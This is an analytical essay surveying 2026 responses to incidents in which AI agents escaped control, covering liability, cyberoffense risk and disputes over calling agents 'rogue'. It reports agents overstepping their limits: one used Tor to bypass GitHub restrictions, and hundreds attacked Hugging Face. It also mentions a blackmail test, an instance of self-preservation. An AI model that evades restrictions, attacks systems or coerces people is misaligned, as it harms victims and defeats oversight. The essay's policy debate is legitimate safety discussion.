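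The agent used Tor, software that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. This triggered a security alert, which led the institute to catch it. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly count the case as support, since a more careful agent would have avoided such a conspicuous tool. But the agent failed because of one bad choice, and a later model could easily choose better.

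### Between security practitioners and the safety community

Kapoor and Narayanan offered their essay as a middle ground between two groups. Cybersecurity practitioners, they wrote, had largely blamed the incidents on companies that failed to take basic precautions, and did not think AI had reached a new level of hacking skill. The AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work to prevent AI catastrophes, had largely seen them as a crisis for alignment. It expected agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make loss-of-control incidents more common and more damaging.

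Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the July break-in. LeCun's analysis reached roughly the same conclusions but went little further. Kapoor and Narayanan do not accept that companies need only apply 30-year-old security methods to a new kind of software, because they expect more capable agents to require better controls than anyone has now. They agree with the safety community that research and new policies are urgent, but expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment.

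Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the safety community about what makes an escaped agent dangerous. In their account, safety researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume it could cause an endless list of harms. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defenses against each one.

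This approach is practical, since nobody can prepare for an endless list of dangers. But it works only if people identify the right dangers in time. A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking and had left military AI out of their analysis. Their policy of resilience partly addresses this problem, because early-warning systems and technically skilled officials would help against harms that nobody had listed.

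### Who should pay for an agent's actions?

Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Liability would address the weak point in their 2025 argument about markets. If OpenAI had to cover the losses of a company its agents attacked, it would have a financial reason to prevent break-ins that do not hurt its own customers.

Kapoor and Narayanan, like the White House, want lawsuits to help keep AI safe, but they also want standards for companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the administration wanted lawsuits instead of new rules. Experts warned that American law might not cover rogue agents, and Congress was drafting bills. Weil (2026) proposed three changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* to make companies answer for their systems'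 conduct.

Laws against hacking usually require that somebody meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI did, so a lawsuit under those laws could fail. A victim could sue for negligence instead, and it would help the case that Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the July break-in. But they also say that control is not a solved problem, so a future company might take every reasonable precaution, lose control of its agents anyway and owe nothing under ordinary negligence rules. A stricter rule would make the company pay even if it had not been careless.

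Lawmakers would also have to decide who is responsible for an agent. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so that case is simple. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it carelessly, the developer, the user or both could be responsible. Making the developer pay would discourage the open releases that Narayanan and Kapoor have defended since 2023.

Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a hypothetical test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion, and society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But a company worth $100 billion would have an expected loss of only $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged in 2025 that the threat of bankruptcy has this limit.

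Standards for how companies govern themselves could cover part of this gap, because they apply before anyone is hurt. Kapoor and Narayanan call them "a key way to pace the frontier", borrowing a phrase from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and hope they will end the companies' habit of moving fast and breaking things. They want companies to turn existing research into usable tools and to change their organizations so that staff use them. OpenAI's experience shows why they emphasize organization, since the leaders who restarted the tests had not grasped what another team had already seen.

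By supporting these standards, Narayanan and Kapoor move closer to supporting regulation of how companies develop AI. In 2025, they thought regulators were right to focus on how people use it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They can support a rule about internal testing and still reject nonproliferation, because such a rule need not determine who may build a model or release its weights. The rule would probably slow development somewhat, and their use of Amodei's phrase suggests that they accept this.

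### Why they put hacking first

Kapoor and Narayanan name cyberoffense, the use of AI to attack computer systems, as an urgent risk because it has unusual properties that let agents carry it out by themselves. For example, a hacking agent needs only a computer and a connection, while a biological attacker needs materials. The agent can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. Its victims never decide to adopt it, so the slow diffusion central to the 2025 theory does little to protect them.

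Slow diffusion can even help attackers, since defenders need time to adopt new tools and install updates. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that AI helps defenders find flaws first. They now consider it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defense. They say that nobody can be certain yet but that the evidence justifies urgent action.

An episode in October showed both effects. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. One of the flaws could let an attacker take control of the server behind any site that had not installed the fix. The people who found it were trying to get it repaired, as one would expect from the 2025 argument. They planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the news came out more than six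 hours early.

Dan Lorenc, who had decided to release repaired versions early, said his team had independently found the same flaw the night it learned that something was coming. If several teams can find a flaw that quickly, secrecy gives defenders little time. After that, much depends on how soon ordinary website owners install an update, and many are slow.

The following week, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that most of the important hacks so far had been done by people testing defenses, so there had been no major damage. Testers had reached Anthropic's internal messages by exploiting flaws in other companies' software. Kapoor and Narayanan could count this as more evidence of continuity, since alarming demonstrations came before any serious harm, but Mowshowitz thought defenders were "playing on borrowed time".

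In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, agreed that people should worry about cheap, AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure rather than a rogue superintelligence. Duncan was just as worried that a few companies would use fear to shut everyone else out of the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals need to avoid that result, since badly designed liability rules and governance standards could strengthen the companies whose failures prompted them.

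### Critics of the word "rogue"

Other writers also denied that AI agents were "going rogue" without concluding that they were safe. Moody called the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for headlines but hides important issues. He still treated the incidents as worrying and reported them in detail, including Cotra's finding that 700 agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face.

The essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) makes a more philosophical argument. Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and co-author Nobel Suhendra, an Oxford student, see a contradiction in the idea of rogue AI, which would be an all-powerful general intelligence yet unable to notice that carrying out an instruction literally has become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and reconsider the instruction. They call language models "plot extenders",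 which continue a story from within and cannot question it. On this view, both Anthropic's blackmail test and the Hugging Face break-in show the limits of AI's generality.

Archer and Suhendra may be right about language models, but their argument gives little reassurance about what the models can do. An AI agent that disabled a hospital's computers would do the same harm whether or not it had general intelligence. The contradiction also disappears if a system can understand what people want without pursuing it, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents suggests they had some grasp of the limits they broke. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the agents had only produced plausible sentences. In any case, they accept that AI poses real risks and think people can control those risks.

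Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objected to the language of both fear and hype. That September, President Trump had told the United Nations that whoever won "super intelligence" would win overall. Sinha thought such terms, like talk of rogue minds, misdirected public concern and hindered effective regulation. Vague language can do that, but the incidents also had a specific effect on policy. Within weeks, Congress was working on liability for AI agents.

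In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) made the strongest version of the distraction claim that autumn. He thought existential risk deserved some attention, but that a fixation on apocalypse distracted from harms AI was already causing, often because people overrated the technology. His worst example was from the war in Iran. He wrote that the US military had relied too heavily on AI to choose targets and had bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. None of the known agent break-ins did comparable harm. The case also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's decision to put military AI on their list of specific risks.

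Grossman argued that governments already have proven ways to handle disruptive technologies, and that people who oppose using them find apocalyptic fantasies a useful distraction. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that familiar tools such as liability can do much of what is needed. But their September essay makes it harder to treat loss of control as a fantasy, because they describe it as a present problem that needs new research as well as existing laws.

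Criticism of the word "normal" also continued. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) objected to the label itself, treating its use as at least a rhetorical choice. The word can make a technology sound like something schools and workplaces have to accept, even though Narayanan and Kapoor never used it to mean unimportant.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares read the same events

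Yudkowsky and colleagues described the summer's agents in terms Moody would reject. They repeated the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's account of a series of secret AI "civilizations" inside OpenAI, and wrote that the agents had chosen leaders, pressured one another and investigated their own mortality. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published the day after Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, Soares (2026) argued that people must heed the warning signs immediately.

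Both sides therefore agree that a warning came before any catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan see a chance to improve defenses step by step while the agents are still clumsy. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that practice on clumsy agents would prepare anyone for a superintelligence, and they expect no second chance after the first serious failure at that level. The incidents do little to settle the disagreement, because both views allow for agents of this ability to escape, do limited damage and leave evidence behind. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on investments and policies that companies and governments had mostly not yet made, and Yudkowsky and Soares would not trust those measures to contain a superintelligence even if they were in place.
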